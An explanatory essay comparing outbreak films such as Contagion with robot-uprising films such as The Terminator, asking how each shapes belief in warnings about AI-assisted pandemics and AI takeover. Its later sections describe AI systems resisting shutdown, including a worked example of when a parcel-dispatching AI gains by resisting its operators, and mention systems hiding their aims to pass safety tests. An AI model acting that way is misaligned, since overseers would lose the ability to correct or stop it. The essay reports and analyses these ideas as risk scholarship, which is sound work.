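# Pandemic fiction, robot-uprising fiction and how seriously people take AI risk

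## The two kinds of story and the AI warnings they resemble

Two warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) resemble the plots of well-known films. The warning that AI could help someone cause a pandemic resembles outbreak films such as *Contagion* (2011), in which a new virus spreads around the world. The warning that AI systems could escape human control resembles *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer turns on the people who built it. Some writers on AI think outbreak films make the pandemic warning easier to believe, while robot films make the loss-of-control warning sound silly. Others think robot films help people grasp the danger, and still others think both kinds of film give a false picture of the dangers.

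*Contagion* only partly resembles the AI warning, which concerns people who would engineer a pathogen and release it on purpose. The film's virus spreads naturally from a bat to a pig and then to people. Some other outbreak stories begin with a pathogen that people made or released, including the films *12 Monkeys* (1995) and *28 Days Later* (2002) and Richard Preston's late-1990s novel *The Cobra Event*.

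### Cultural scripts

A cultural script is a familiar storyline that people use to work out what is happening in a new situation and what will happen next. Suppose an office worker sees a colleague walk into the manager's room, where someone from human resources is sitting with a folder, and the door closes. She concludes that he is losing his job and expects him to pack a box and leave before lunch. Nobody has told her why they are meeting or how it will end, so she takes both from a storyline she already knows. She may well be right, but the folder could also hold the papers for a promotion.

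Mistakes of this kind can do more harm than an awkward conversation. In the interview *COVID-19 and the Outbreak Narrative* (Wald and Weed, April 2020), Priscilla Wald, a professor of English at Duke University, recalls that in the early years of HIV, people called the disease "gay-related immune deficiency". Those who took it for a disease of gay men looked for its cause in some of the wrong places and were slow to suspect the blood supply. Haemophiliacs were also falling ill, which should have been a clue.

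### The outbreak story

An outbreak story is fiction in which a disease emerges and spreads while scientists and officials fight it. In *Contagious*, Wald (2008) found the same plot in scientific publications, journalism, novels and films, and named it the "outbreak narrative". It begins when someone identifies an emerging infection, follows the infection through global networks of contact, and ends with the epidemiological work that contains it. Figures such as Patient Zero and the superspreader recur across these accounts.

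Wald traces the modern version to a 1989 conference on emerging viruses at the US National Institutes of Health. Specialists there argued that people were moving into new habitats, meeting microbes they had no immunity to, and carrying them quickly around the world through trade and travel. They concluded that development practices had to change. As Wald and Weed describe it, that conclusion did not reach the public. The scientists had written of "microbial warfare" and of microbes as border-crossers, and journalists adopted these metaphors, followed by novelists and film-makers. In the resulting stories, heroic researchers battle an enemy microbe with humanity's survival at stake, and humanity gets a second chance at the end. The disease nearly always travels from the global South to the global North. Wald objects that a war implies an enemy, and that an audience watching the enemy stops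 looking at the human practices that let the disease emerge.

Wald also thinks that the plot affects real responses. In a review also titled *Contagious*, Thacker (2009) summarises her claim that people distort or exaggerate a new disease to fit the formula, and that this has at times hampered the response to infections such as HIV. Thacker, who worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), found the thesis interesting. The plot's reach makes the claim plausible. *Emerging Infectious Diseases and Disease Emergence*, a survey of scholarship on the subject, reports Wald's view that North Americans have learned about such diseases mainly from books, newspapers and films. Her method, though, is the close reading of texts and their history, which can establish that a plot recurs and suggest how it misled people in a particular case, but cannot measure how much an audience's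 beliefs change.

The genre is much older than the 1989 conference. *New ways* (Morgan, 2021) begins the genre's history with Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), in which a pandemic destroys European civilisation and the narrator believes he is the only survivor. Shelley's characters blame bad air, because she wrote before germ theory. Soon after the theory arrived, writers began to imagine germs as weapons. In H. G. Wells's short story "The Stolen Bacillus" (1894), an anarchist tries to steal a vial of cholera to put into London's water supply.

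Deliberate or careless release has been a staple ever since. In Stephen King's novel *The Stand* (1978), a weaponised influenza that kills 99.4% of people escapes from a secret US defence laboratory. The disease in Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain* (1969) comes from space, but Morgan judges that plot far rarer than the one in which terrorists, armies or negligent officials release a modified disease. *Microbial pathogens in the movies* (Sánchez-Angulo, 2023), a guide for microbiology teachers, lists bioweapons as a theme in *Outbreak* (1995), *Mission: Impossible II* (2000), both versions of *The Crazies* (1973 and 2010) and *28 Days Later*. The label fits *28 Days Later* loosely, because its activists only want to free some laboratory chimpanzees and do not understand what the animals carry. In *12 Monkeys*, a laboratory assistant steals a lethal virus and sets off by plane to spread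 it from city to city. In *The Cobra Event*, which President Bill Clinton read, a lone attacker tests an engineered virus on New Yorkers.

*Contagion* belongs to the other branch of the genre, in which the disease is natural. Steven Soderbergh directed it from a script by Scott Z. Burns, who consulted epidemiologists and virologists. Beth Emhoff, an American businesswoman, comes home to Minneapolis from Hong Kong feeling slightly ill, after meeting a former lover during a stop in Chicago. Two days later she has a seizure and dies. Her young son also dies, but her husband Mitch is immune and stays shut in at home with his teenage daughter. Officials from the Department of Homeland Security tell Ellis Cheever of the CDC that they suspect a biological weapon. He sends an investigator, Erin Mears, to trace everyone who met Beth. Mears catches the virus, dies, and is buried in a mass grave.

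The virus, MEV-1, combines genetic material from pig and bat viruses. It spreads through droplets and touched surfaces, and after a mutation each patient infects four others on average. Scientists in the film expect it to reach one person in twelve and to kill between 25% and 30% of those it infects. Cities go into quarantine, and people loot shops. A blogger, Alan Krumwiede, falsely claims that a herbal remedy cured him, and crowds storm pharmacies to get it. A researcher disobeys an order to destroy his samples and finds a way to grow the virus in cells. Ally Hextall of the CDC uses his discovery to make a vaccine, then successfully tests it by injecting herself and visiting her infected father. The CDC allocates doses by a lottery of birth dates. By that time 26 million people have died worldwide.

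Only the closing flashback explains where the virus came from. A bulldozer from Beth's own company knocks down a tree in China and disturbs a colony of bats. One bat drops a piece of banana into a pig farm, a pig eats it, and a casino chef in Macau handles the slaughtered pig and then shakes Beth's hand without washing his own. McGuire (2021), in *COVID-19, Contagion, and Vaccine Optimism*, finds most of Wald's plot in the film. Beth is the superspreader, blamed as much for her affair as for her travel. McGuire thinks the explanation that points to deforestation may come too late to shift that blame, since it arrives in the last minute. The vaccine is the real hero, and its arrival returns life to much as it was before.

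### The robot-uprising story

In a robot-uprising story, human-made machines turn on people and try to rule or destroy them. The word "robot" comes from one such story, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* ("Rossum's Universal Robots"), which appeared in print in 1920 and premiered in Prague in January 1921. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* traces the word to the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. In the play, a factory makes the robots, which contain no metal, by a chemical and biological process and sells them as workers.

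The robots in Čapek's play get better at their work while humans lose the ability to have children. *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*, in Engelsberg Ideas, describes the robots gradually becoming aware of their exploitation, forming unions, and then rising up. Helena, a sympathetic human, burns the only copy of the recipe for making robots to stop the danger, but in New Atlas's account this leaves the humans with nothing to bargain with. The robots spare one man, the clerk Alquist, because he works with his hands. Their leader, Radius, says early on, "I want to be master over others." Jordan reads the play as an attack on mechanisation and the cult of efficiency, and thinks it owes much to *Frankenstein* (1818), Mary Shelley's novel about a scientist and the creature he makes.

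In later versions the machines still revolt, but the conflict is mostly about who can switch them off rather than the oppression of workers, as it was in Čapek. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. After it reports a fault that the crew cannot find, two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips and kills everyone aboard except one man, who climbs into its memory bank and shuts it down piece by piece. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer that nobody can interfere with. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. By the end of the film, Colossus rules the world and promises to end war, which is roughly what its makers had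 asked it to do.

*The Terminator*, which James Cameron directed and wrote with Gale Anne Hurd, is a chase story with that quarrel as its background. In the film's future, an American defence company has built Skynet, a computer network that controls the country's weapons. Skynet comes to see all humans as a threat and starts a nuclear war, and its machines then hunt the survivors. By 2029 a human resistance led by John Connor has beaten it. Skynet's last move is to send a Terminator, a robot killer covered in living flesh, back to 1984 to murder John's mother, Sarah, before he is born. John sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Reese fathers John before dying, and Sarah crushes the robot in a hydraulic press.

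*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) takes place in 1995. Sarah is in a secure hospital because she has tried to prevent a war that nobody else believes is coming. Skynet has sent a second killer, a shape-shifting liquid-metal robot called the T-1000, to find John, who is now a boy. The adult John of 2029 has sent a captured and reprogrammed Terminator to protect his younger self. It is a T-800, the same model that once hunted Sarah. The boy learns that it must obey him, forbids it to kill people, and takes it to free his mother.

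Sarah learns from the T-800 how the war will begin. The engineer Miles Dyson is developing a new processor from the remains of the 1984 robot. Military aircraft fitted with it will fly perfectly without crews, so Congress will fund Skynet, a system that takes strategic decisions away from humans. Skynet will go online on 4 August 1997, learn rapidly, and become self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it will launch missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back at the United States. Sarah sets out to kill Dyson but cannot do it. Once Dyson hears what his work will lead to, he helps to destroy it, and he dies blowing up his laboratory. The T-1000 follows the others to a steel mill, where they push it into molten metal. The T-800 then has Sarah lower it in too, so that nobody can build Skynet from its parts.

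Skynet never appears on screen in either film; viewers see its robots. The robots are not all bad, since the T-800 spends much of the sequel learning to value human life. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a chapter in an open textbook, Curtin claims that most viewers instead remember the apocalypse and the dangerous machines. That may be true, but Curtin offers no audience data.

### The warnings beside the stories

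An AI-enabled pandemic is an outbreak that people cause deliberately with the help of AI. The AI needs no aims of its own. It supplies some of the knowledge or skill that a person who wants to do harm lacks. Critics of this warning mostly dispute how much AI can add, since an attacker would still need materials, a place to work and practical experience.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. The usual argument for this risk is that developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out every rule, so a system may end up with goals they did not intend, and they may fail to notice. A capable system with almost any long-term goal would then have reason to avoid being shut down and to gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. If people have given it access to computers, money or weapons, they may be unable to stop it. The argument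 does not require the system to hate humans, be conscious or have a robot body. Sceptics question several of the steps, in particular whether trained systems will have stable long-term goals at all.

| | *Contagion* | AI-enabled pandemic | *Terminator 2* | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Nobody on purpose; a company clears forest and a virus crosses to people | A person or group, using AI as a helper | Skynet, a military computer network | One or more AI systems that people built and connected |
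| Why | No motive | Ideology, revenge or extortion | To survive when its operators try to shut it down | Goals that differ from what the developers intended |
| By what means | Breath, touch and air travel | A pathogen that someone makes or obtains, then releases | Nuclear missiles, then armed robots | Open: hacking, persuasion, or powers that people hand over |
| How fast | Days to the first deaths, months to a vaccine | Hidden preparation, then the pace of an epidemic | 25 days from going online to nuclear war | Disputed: a sudden seizure or a gradual loss over years |
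| Who responds | Health agencies and laboratory scientists | Health agencies, police, intelligence services and AI companies | A mother, her son, an engineer and a reprogrammed robot | AI developers and governments |
| How it ends | A vaccine, after 26 million deaths | Open; an attacker could strike again | The heroes destroy the technology and seem to prevent the war | Humans do not regain control |
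| Real precedent | Many natural pandemics, including those of 1918 and 2020 | Small biological attacks, such as the anthrax letters of 2001; no known deliberate pandemic | None | No takeover; people dispute what would count as a partial case |

*Contagion* resembles the pandemic warning once the disease begins to spread, but has almost nothing in common with it before then. The film gives viewers a good idea of quarantine, contact tracing and the wait for a vaccine, but doesn't show why or how a person would start an outbreak. *The Cobra Event* and *12 Monkeys* do include an attacker, but no AI system helps him, and people dispute whether AI really could.

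*Terminator 2* fits its warning better in that respect. People build a system, connect it to weapons and find that it acts against them when they try to switch it off. The takeover argument has a counterpart to each of these events, but not to the time travel or the humanoid killers. In the films, Skynet also suddenly becomes self-aware, whereas the argument requires only an AI with a badly chosen goal and enough access. *Colossus* is closer to the warning on this point, because its machine pursues peace by threatening cities.

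The last row matters when comparing the two films. Pandemics have happened many times, but a machine uprising never has. If an audience finds *Contagion* more believable than *The Terminator*, this difference could be the main reason, rather than how either film tells its story.

### How a story could change a belief

Perceived realism is how far an audience judges that a story could happen as shown. The claim that *Contagion* helps a warning and *The Terminator* hurts one relies on this idea. A viewer may find the people in a film believable but its technology absurd, and a single overall realism score can hide that difference.

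Narrative transportation is the state of being absorbed in a story. Researchers think it makes people less likely to argue against the story, because a viewer who is worrying about John Connor in the Terminator films has little attention left to question whether an air force would give a computer control of its missiles. Transportation does not depend on a plausible premise, so a robot film could in principle be as persuasive as an outbreak film.

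Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a kind of media shapes beliefs about the real world. George Gerbner, an American communication scholar, developed it to explain why heavy television viewers might see the world as more violent than it is. The theory is about the effects of seeing similar stories for years, so an experiment with a single film cannot test it properly.

Priming means bringing a subject to mind before asking a question, to see whether the answer changes. A researcher could mention *The Terminator* to half of a survey sample, ask everyone how dangerous AI is, and compare the two halves. A difference would show that the reminder affected the answers, though the effect might fade within the hour.

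The availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, is the habit of judging an event more likely the more easily examples of it come to mind. Remembering real outbreaks makes another one seem more likely. It is less clear that remembering Skynet does the same for an AI uprising, because people know it comes from a film and may discount it.

Fictional evidence is a story that someone treats as an observed case. A person who expects AI to attack when its operators try to switch it off, because Skynet did, is using fictional evidence. So is a person who concludes that AI cannot be dangerous because Skynet is ridiculous.

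## The view that outbreak films lend credibility and robot films take it away

Some people think outbreak films make it easier to believe that AI could help someone cause a pandemic, while robot films make it harder to believe that an AI system could escape human control. Their argument starts with a listener who knows too little about either subject to check these claims, so she compares each with the nearest thing she can picture. She pictures something like *Contagion* for the pandemic and a robot with a gun for the loss of control. The doctors and officials in *Contagion* do roughly what she would expect, while the robot seems silly to her, so she finds the pandemic warning more believable. Legislators who say they are not worried about the Terminator may be doing the same thing.

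This argument has one weak step, because the outbreak in *Contagion* is natural, while the one in the AI warning is deliberate. The first support for the other steps comes from how the film-makers worked.

### How *Contagion* came to look real

Burns and Soderbergh decided from the start that the film should be realistic, not sensational, according to Sánchez-Angulo. Their advisers included Ian Lipkin, an epidemiologist at Columbia University who specialises in identifying new viruses, and Larry Brilliant, who had worked on the campaign to eradicate smallpox in India. The filmmakers drew on the SARS epidemic of 2002–04 for the course of events. They based the virus on Nipah, which bats carry and which kills a large share of the people who catch it, and imagined it merging with a pig virus from the same family as mumps. They wanted a disease as deadly as Nipah and as contagious as mumps.

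Morgan notes that Ian Sussman, the researcher in *Contagion* who refuses to destroy his samples, is loosely based on Lipkin. In 2020 Lipkin told the BBC that he and his colleagues had made the film to prevent something like the COVID-19 pandemic. In a BuzzFeed interview quoted by 9to5Mac (2020), the producer Michael Shamberg called it "very deliberately designed to be a cautionary film" and added, "We got the science right". So the film's makers wanted audiences to believe its warning.

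Much of the film shows people doing their jobs. Mears explains to officials in Minnesota how many others each patient will infect, and writes the number on a whiteboard. The officials worry about alarming the public before the busiest shopping weekend of the year. An investigator from the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews security footage from the casino in Macau to see whom Beth touched. The CDC, the WHO and the Department of Homeland Security appear under their own names.

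Showing procedure could make an outbreak film's story feel possible in two ways. First, a viewer who has sat through a slow meeting or watched a health official on the news can tell whether similar scenes look right. If they do, she has some reason to trust the laboratory scenes too, even though she can't judge the virology. Second, she sees who notices the first cluster of cases, who gets the phone call and what that person does about it. She can follow how one event leads to the next, so she doesn't have to accept a collapse without explanation.

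Experts vouched for the film too. Larry Madoff, an epidemiologist who ran ProMED, an early-warning service for new diseases, reviewed it for *The Atlantic* in 2011. According to the headline, an event like this would almost certainly occur. In Morgan's account, Madoff largely praised the science and the portrayal of the CDC and the WHO. But ProMED had picked up SARS before any official notification, and he was disappointed that the only character working outside the official agencies, the blogger Krumwiede, turned out to be a crook.

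Realistic institutions alone don't make an outbreak film credible. *Outbreak* (1995) also follows scientists in protective suits as they trace a chain of infection, and Sánchez-Angulo finds its discussions of transmission and quarantine worthwhile. But its virus kills everyone it infects within 48 hours, and the carrier is a capuchin monkey supposedly from Africa, where capuchins do not live. The heroes find the monkey and get enough serum from it to treat 2,700 people, whereas the science in *Contagion* takes months and is mostly dull.

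### What the film got right and wrong

The makers of outbreak films were right about much of what happens when a new respiratory virus spreads, including quarantines, hoarding, false cures and the race for a vaccine. They were less reliable about how deadly the disease would be and how quickly people could stop it.

MEV-1's death rate of 25% to 30% is plausible for a rare infection but very high for a disease that spreads worldwide. Nipah, a rare infection, killed 17 of the 19 people who caught it in a 2018 outbreak in the Indian state of Kerala. Sánchez-Angulo cites estimates that the influenza of 1918–20 infected 500 million people and killed between 17 and 100 million, or 3% to 20% of them. COVID-19 killed roughly 1% or less of the people it infected in 2020. Someone who expects the next pandemic to look like *Contagion* will therefore expect a much deadlier disease than the ones that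 have spread worldwide.

The film errs in the opposite direction on the vaccine. Hextall has a working vaccine within months because she skips most of the testing. This was very optimistic by the standards of 2011, when the fastest vaccine on record, for mumps, had taken about four years. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the general public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, following trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. The film's timeline was therefore more realistic than it seemed in 2011, though still too short.

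Neither mistake does much to stop a viewer believing in the outbreak. She would need to know the fatality rate of influenza or the history of the mumps vaccine to notice them, and even then would have no reason to doubt that pandemics happen. *The Terminator*'s inventions are harder to overlook.

### The objections that *The Terminator* supplies

A person who has seen the Terminator films can raise several objections without knowing anything about AI. Nobody can travel through time. A robot in a human body is one machine in one place, so soldiers could shoot it. Computers have no feelings, so they cannot hate anyone. Many people doubt that a computer could ever become conscious, and 29 August 1997, the date on which one does so in the films, passed without a nuclear war.

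These are good objections to the films, but not to the argument for AI takeover, which doesn't depend on hatred, consciousness or humanoid robots. On this view, someone who has found reasons to dismiss Skynet feels that she has refuted the researchers as well. A police psychologist in The Terminator is similarly dismissive when Reese describes the future. He listens with interest and concludes that Reese is delusional.

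Eden (2016) makes the fullest complaint about this in *The Singularity Controversy*. Eden belonged to the Sapience Project, a London think tank, and had co-edited a 2013 collection of essays on the technological singularity, with a critic's rebuttal after each essay. The singularity is the idea that machines or enhanced humans will become far more intelligent than people are now and change human affairs beyond recognition. Eden writes that most of the contributors explicitly rejected the robot uprising, yet critics often attacked film plots as if the researchers had proposed them. He cites articles in the *Guardian* and *Ars Technica* as examples of critics attributing a film plot to authors who had taken care to reject it.

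According to Eden, most of these researchers fear machine indifference. People hunted the sea mink, a North American animal, to extinction for its fur, without setting out to exterminate it. Builders who destroy an anthill to make way for a motorway have nothing against ants. Eden also repeats an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which well-meaning programmers give a superintelligent machine the goal of making paperclips, and it turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The objection that computers cannot hate doesn't address this fear, because the researchers agree that a spontaneous outburst of machine hatred is very unlikely.

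Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons, has made a similar complaint about the press. She said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the institute's early days of campaigning on AI, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She added that people trying to imagine a powerful AI tend to picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malevolence. Readers of the articles about the institute would have seen the killer robot before the institute's argument, and might have taken the argument as a defence of the killer-robot scenario.

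Javorsky and Eden both had a stake in the dispute. She was describing coverage of her own organisation from memory, and "every article" may be a figure of speech. He was defending his own field, and he offers two named examples and no count. He also reports facts that suggest the film was less important. Scientists and philosophers, including Stephen Hawking, had themselves used films to explain what they meant. Critics could also dismiss the warning without mentioning Skynet. They called the subject the "rapture of the nerds" or compared it to a religion, and an American think tank called Hawking and Elon Musk luddites.

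The two complaints show that journalists and critics invoked the film. Only surveys and experiments with audiences can show whether it lowered anyone's belief in the danger, but an older experiment suggests how that might happen.

### When a danger is hard to imagine

By the early 1980s, psychologists had repeatedly found that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. In one study, people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to think it more likely to happen to them. In another, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when later offered it. The usual explanation was the availability heuristic. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked what would happen if people struggled to imagine an event.

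The researchers told students that an invented disease, "Hyposcenia-B", was becoming more common on their campus. Half the students read that it caused low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches, which almost everyone has had. The other half read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver, and few people know what an inflamed liver feels like.

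The researchers then split each half again to make four groups, as the security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)*. Two groups read their description and estimated how likely they were to catch the disease. The other two imagined having the symptoms for three weeks as they read, then wrote a detailed account of how they would feel before giving their estimate.

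Among the students who only read about the disease, it made little difference which symptoms they had read about. Compared with these readers, students who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who struggled to imagine the difficult symptoms thought they were less likely to. Trying to picture the illness lowered the second group's estimates, apparently because they took the difficulty of imagining it as a sign that it would not happen.

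A similar effect can also occur with events that people know to be rare. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004) reports two experiments in which mock jurors considered a DNA match between a defendant and a crime scene. The jurors gave more weight to the defendant's claim that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

Applied to the two films, the argument is that someone who hears about a pandemic can picture the fever, the crowded hospital and the empty shelves, partly because *Contagion* has shown them to her. Like the muscle aches, they are easy to imagine. To take an AI takeover seriously, she has to picture a computer system that gains influence over months, without hating anyone, by means the speaker usually doesn't specify. This is much harder to imagine, as the inflamed liver was, and the more sincerely she tries,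 the less likely a takeover may seem.

Skynet is very easy to imagine, which is a problem for this view. If ease of imagining were all that mattered, *The Terminator* ought to make a takeover seem more likely. Defenders of the view can reply that the film makes the wrong thing easy to imagine. The listener vividly pictures a metal skeleton with red eyes, rejects it because she knows it comes from a film, and has nothing to put in its place. That is a reasonable guess, but Sherman and colleagues did not test it. They gave students a disease that sounded real, Hyposcenia-B, which none of them had seen in a film, and had them make up the details themselves.

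Other evidence suggests that imagining a danger does not always change how people judge it. For *A Terrible Future* (2019), researchers asked people to imagine a future terrorist attack while they were abroad, and these people judged terrorism no riskier than a control group did. Participants who found their scenarios more realistic did not see a higher risk either, which is a problem for the view because it depends mainly on realism. The researchers suggest that people may already have such clear images of terrorism from the news that imagining one more attack adds little. If so, *Contagion* may have raised viewers' sense of pandemic risk more in 2011 than it could for anyone who had lived through 2020.

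### From a natural outbreak to a deliberate one

Even if *Contagion* makes a pandemic feel possible, it has no attacker and no AI in it. When Homeland Security officials ask Cheever whether someone could have weaponised bird flu, he tells them that nobody has to, because the birds are already doing it. He turns out to be right that the danger came from nature, and a viewer who took that lesson to heart would worry about deforestation and viruses carried by bats.

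It helps to separate the judgements that go into the AI warning:

chance of an AI-enabled pandemic = (chance that someone tries) × (chance that, with AI's help, they obtain and release a dangerous pathogen) × (chance that it then spreads around the world)

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener puts these at one in ten, one in a hundred and one in five. Multiplied together, they give one in 5,000. She then watches *Contagion*, sees how fast a virus can travel, and doubles the last figure to two in five, which doubles her overall estimate to one in 2,500. But the film provides no evidence about the first two figures, and people argue most about the second. If she thinks AI would be almost useless to an attacker and puts the second figure at one in 100,000, her estimate after the film is one in 2.5 million. Even a film that convinced her that every release would become a pandemic could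 only multiply her original estimate by five, whereas this change in the second figure divides it by a thousand.

Defenders of the view can answer that an outbreak looks much the same whatever started it. Patients develop the same fever, doctors isolate them, and investigators look for everyone they met. In the Nipah outbreak in Kerala, for example, doctors first suspected dengue or rabies. Once tests had confirmed Nipah, officials held a series of meetings about whether the outbreak was natural or caused by bioterrorists. Meanwhile, as Sánchez-Angulo recounts in an entry on *Virus* (2019), an Indian film about these events, health workers wore protective equipment, traced contacts and quarantined 2,000 people without having to settle that question first. A viewer who had learned from *Contagion* how such a response works would have understood most of what was going on in Kerala, even if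 the cause had been bioterrorism.

This is a good reply as far as the consequences are concerned, though a deliberate release would differ in some ways. Police would be looking for a suspect, and health officials would have to plan for a second release while dealing with the first. But someone who learns from *Contagion* that a new virus could overwhelm hospitals and close cities has learned something that also holds for a deliberate release, though not how likely anyone is to manage one.

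In practice people may carry over more than they should. In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo and colleagues studied how people judge risks they have never experienced, such as COVID-19 when it was new. They argue that people imagine a new danger by recalling experiences that resemble it, including some from quite different parts of life. Americans who had been through other health troubles, for instance, were more pessimistic about COVID-19. By the same process, someone who remembers a natural pandemic, or a film about one, might find a deliberate pandemic more believable without asking how an attacker would carry it out.

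But she could also recall stories other than *Contagion*. Films with an attacker, or at least a weapon, tend to be less realistic. In *Mission: Impossible II*, the engineered influenza infects red blood cells, which real influenza viruses do not, and Sánchez-Angulo suggests showing the scene to students as a mistake to explain. The television version of *The Stand* raises the death toll to 99.99% of humanity. Morgan shows that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, writers produced a run of stories about terrorism and disease, including the third season of the thriller series *24* and Dan Brown's novel *Inferno*. A sceptic could use any of these against the pandemic warning, as others use *The Terminator* against the takeover warning.

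In 2020, the idea of an engineered virus also became associated with a thriller plot and unsupported claims about COVID-19. Readers rediscovered *The Eyes of Darkness*, a 1981 thriller by Dean Koontz about a Chinese biological weapon called "Wuhan-400", and electronic sales rose by more than 3,000% in three weeks. Morgan writes that people who believed COVID-19 was a weapon had no evidence, and he finds it depressing that they took their explanation from plots like this one. He accepts that biosecurity deserves vigilance, but calls the escaped bioweapon "the stuff of science fiction and not of our lived reality", which is close to what people say about Skynet.

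Listeners may think of different stories depending on where the speaker starts. If she begins with a hospital filling up, they are likely to think of *Contagion* or of 2020. If she begins with a man in a laboratory and an AI system that answers his questions, they may think of a thriller. Faster vaccines and better ventilation would help against any outbreak, so she can argue for them without mentioning the man. But she has to include him when she argues for limits on what AI systems will explain, because those limits are only worth having if someone like him exists and the AI would meaningfully help him.

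## The view that robot films help people grasp the takeover warning

Other people who worry about AI think researchers should stop apologising for *The Terminator*. They argue that the film already contains the takeover warning and that millions of people have seen it. In their view, a researcher who begins by denying that the risk resembles the film gives up the one part of the subject her listener knows.

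The best-known statements of this view grew out of a podcast. In March 2021 Matthew Yglesias, a political journalist, played a clip from *Terminator 2* to Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, and asked whether it was "for real". Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like the film. She thought that stories about robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject because people found them ridiculous. The pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) disagreed with her in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members already took the danger seriously. skluug, who claimed no expertise, would have told Yglesias that the clip was realistic except for the time travel. Five weeks later Yglesias (2022) agreed with skluug in *The case for Terminator analogies*.

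skluug boils the warning down to two claims: people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet. Yglesias adds what people do to bring the disaster about. They build a system because it thinks faster than they can, and they trust it with the country's defence for the same reason. By the time it alarms them, they cannot switch it off. All of this happens off screen, and he admits that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights instead.

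### Why Skynet fights back

In the clip that Yglesias played, the T-800 tells Sarah and John Connor that when Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and "try to pull the plug." Sarah adds, "Skynet fights back." John asks why Skynet would attack Russia, a friendly country by then. The T-800 explains that the Russian counterattack will eliminate Skynet's enemies at home.

skluug emphasizes that nobody in this exchange mentions hatred. Skynet attacks because people are trying to switch it off, and it picks Russia because that will work. Others shared Piper's complaint. In a 2018 interview with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris dismissed the "Terminator scenario" of spontaneously malicious robots as a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky said that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who illustrated every article with the Terminator, and Javorsky of the Future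 of Life Institute later said much the same. skluug suspects that such critics are remembering *The Matrix* (1999), in which a machine gives a speech calling humanity a plague.

The technical argument leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, notes in its overview of AI dangers that being shut down would hinder a system's progress towards its objectives, so the system can have a reason to stay switched on even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

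Suppose a company uses an AI system to send out parcels, and the system picks whatever gives the best chance that every parcel leaves by evening. If it runs all day, the chance is 90%. If the staff switch it off at noon and finish by hand, the chance is 20%. It could try to stop them, but if it fails they will cancel the day's deliveries. Resisting is then the better choice whenever

(chance that resisting works) × 90% > 20%

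If resisting has a one in ten chance of working, it gives the system only a 9% chance of getting the parcels out, so the system does better to let the staff switch it off. With an eight in ten chance of working, that figure rises to 72%, and the system does better to resist. The calculation would be much the same if the company had asked for invoices or translations, so the argument applies to almost any goal. But the system would have no reason to resist if its task was already complete by noon, or if its goal put obeying the staff first.

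Skynet controls nuclear missiles, so its chance of resisting successfully is high. In the film, as in the argument, people gave it that control because earlier computers had performed so well. Skynet's choice of Russia as a target is a good example of a means to an end.

No character in the dialogue says what Skynet is trying to achieve, or that it needs to survive to achieve it. Yglesias supplies that reasoning himself when he writes that Skynet "can't achieve its goals if it's dead". skluug likewise treats self-preservation as proof that Skynet's motives fit the technical argument. A viewer could just as easily suppose that Skynet wants to live for its own sake, as a person does, and the line about self-awareness encourages that reading. She might then conclude that a machine with no inner life would never resist, even though the parcel system has no inner life and resists once its chances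 are good enough.

In the first film, Kyle Reese gives yet another explanation when he tells Sarah that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". He doesn't mention anyone trying to shut it down. Yglesias assumes that Skynet had instructions to eliminate threats and applied them more widely than its makers intended. That would be a badly specified goal, which can do harm even if nobody tries to turn the system off.

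HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, fits the argument better because he turns on the crew to protect the mission, which he thinks they would endanger by disconnecting him. The BBC article *AI threats* (2023) describes HAL as arguably doing what he was told, though not in the way anyone expected. Rojas (2026) also prefers HAL in *Forget Skynet*, arguing that the real danger may be an AI that fails to understand people rather than one that turns on them. But HAL threatens only the crew of one spacecraft, so his story doesn't convey how much could be at stake.

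Skynet's operators also notice the danger and, in a panic, try to shut it down. The Center for AI Safety warns that a system could hide its aims to pass safety tests, in which case nobody would try to shut it down until it was too late. After the war, the film's machines fight humans on fairly even terms and lose. skluug concedes that the machines never do anything very clever, and explains that there would be no film if humans stood no chance. skluug thinks people who make this complaint should call the risk "worse than Terminator".

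### Why people think of films at all

Listeners compare researchers' warnings to robot films whether or not the researchers like it. In 2023 a British television presenter interviewed a researcher who had warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The presenter, who said he had no experience of the subject, told him, "I think of the Terminator, I think of Skynet".

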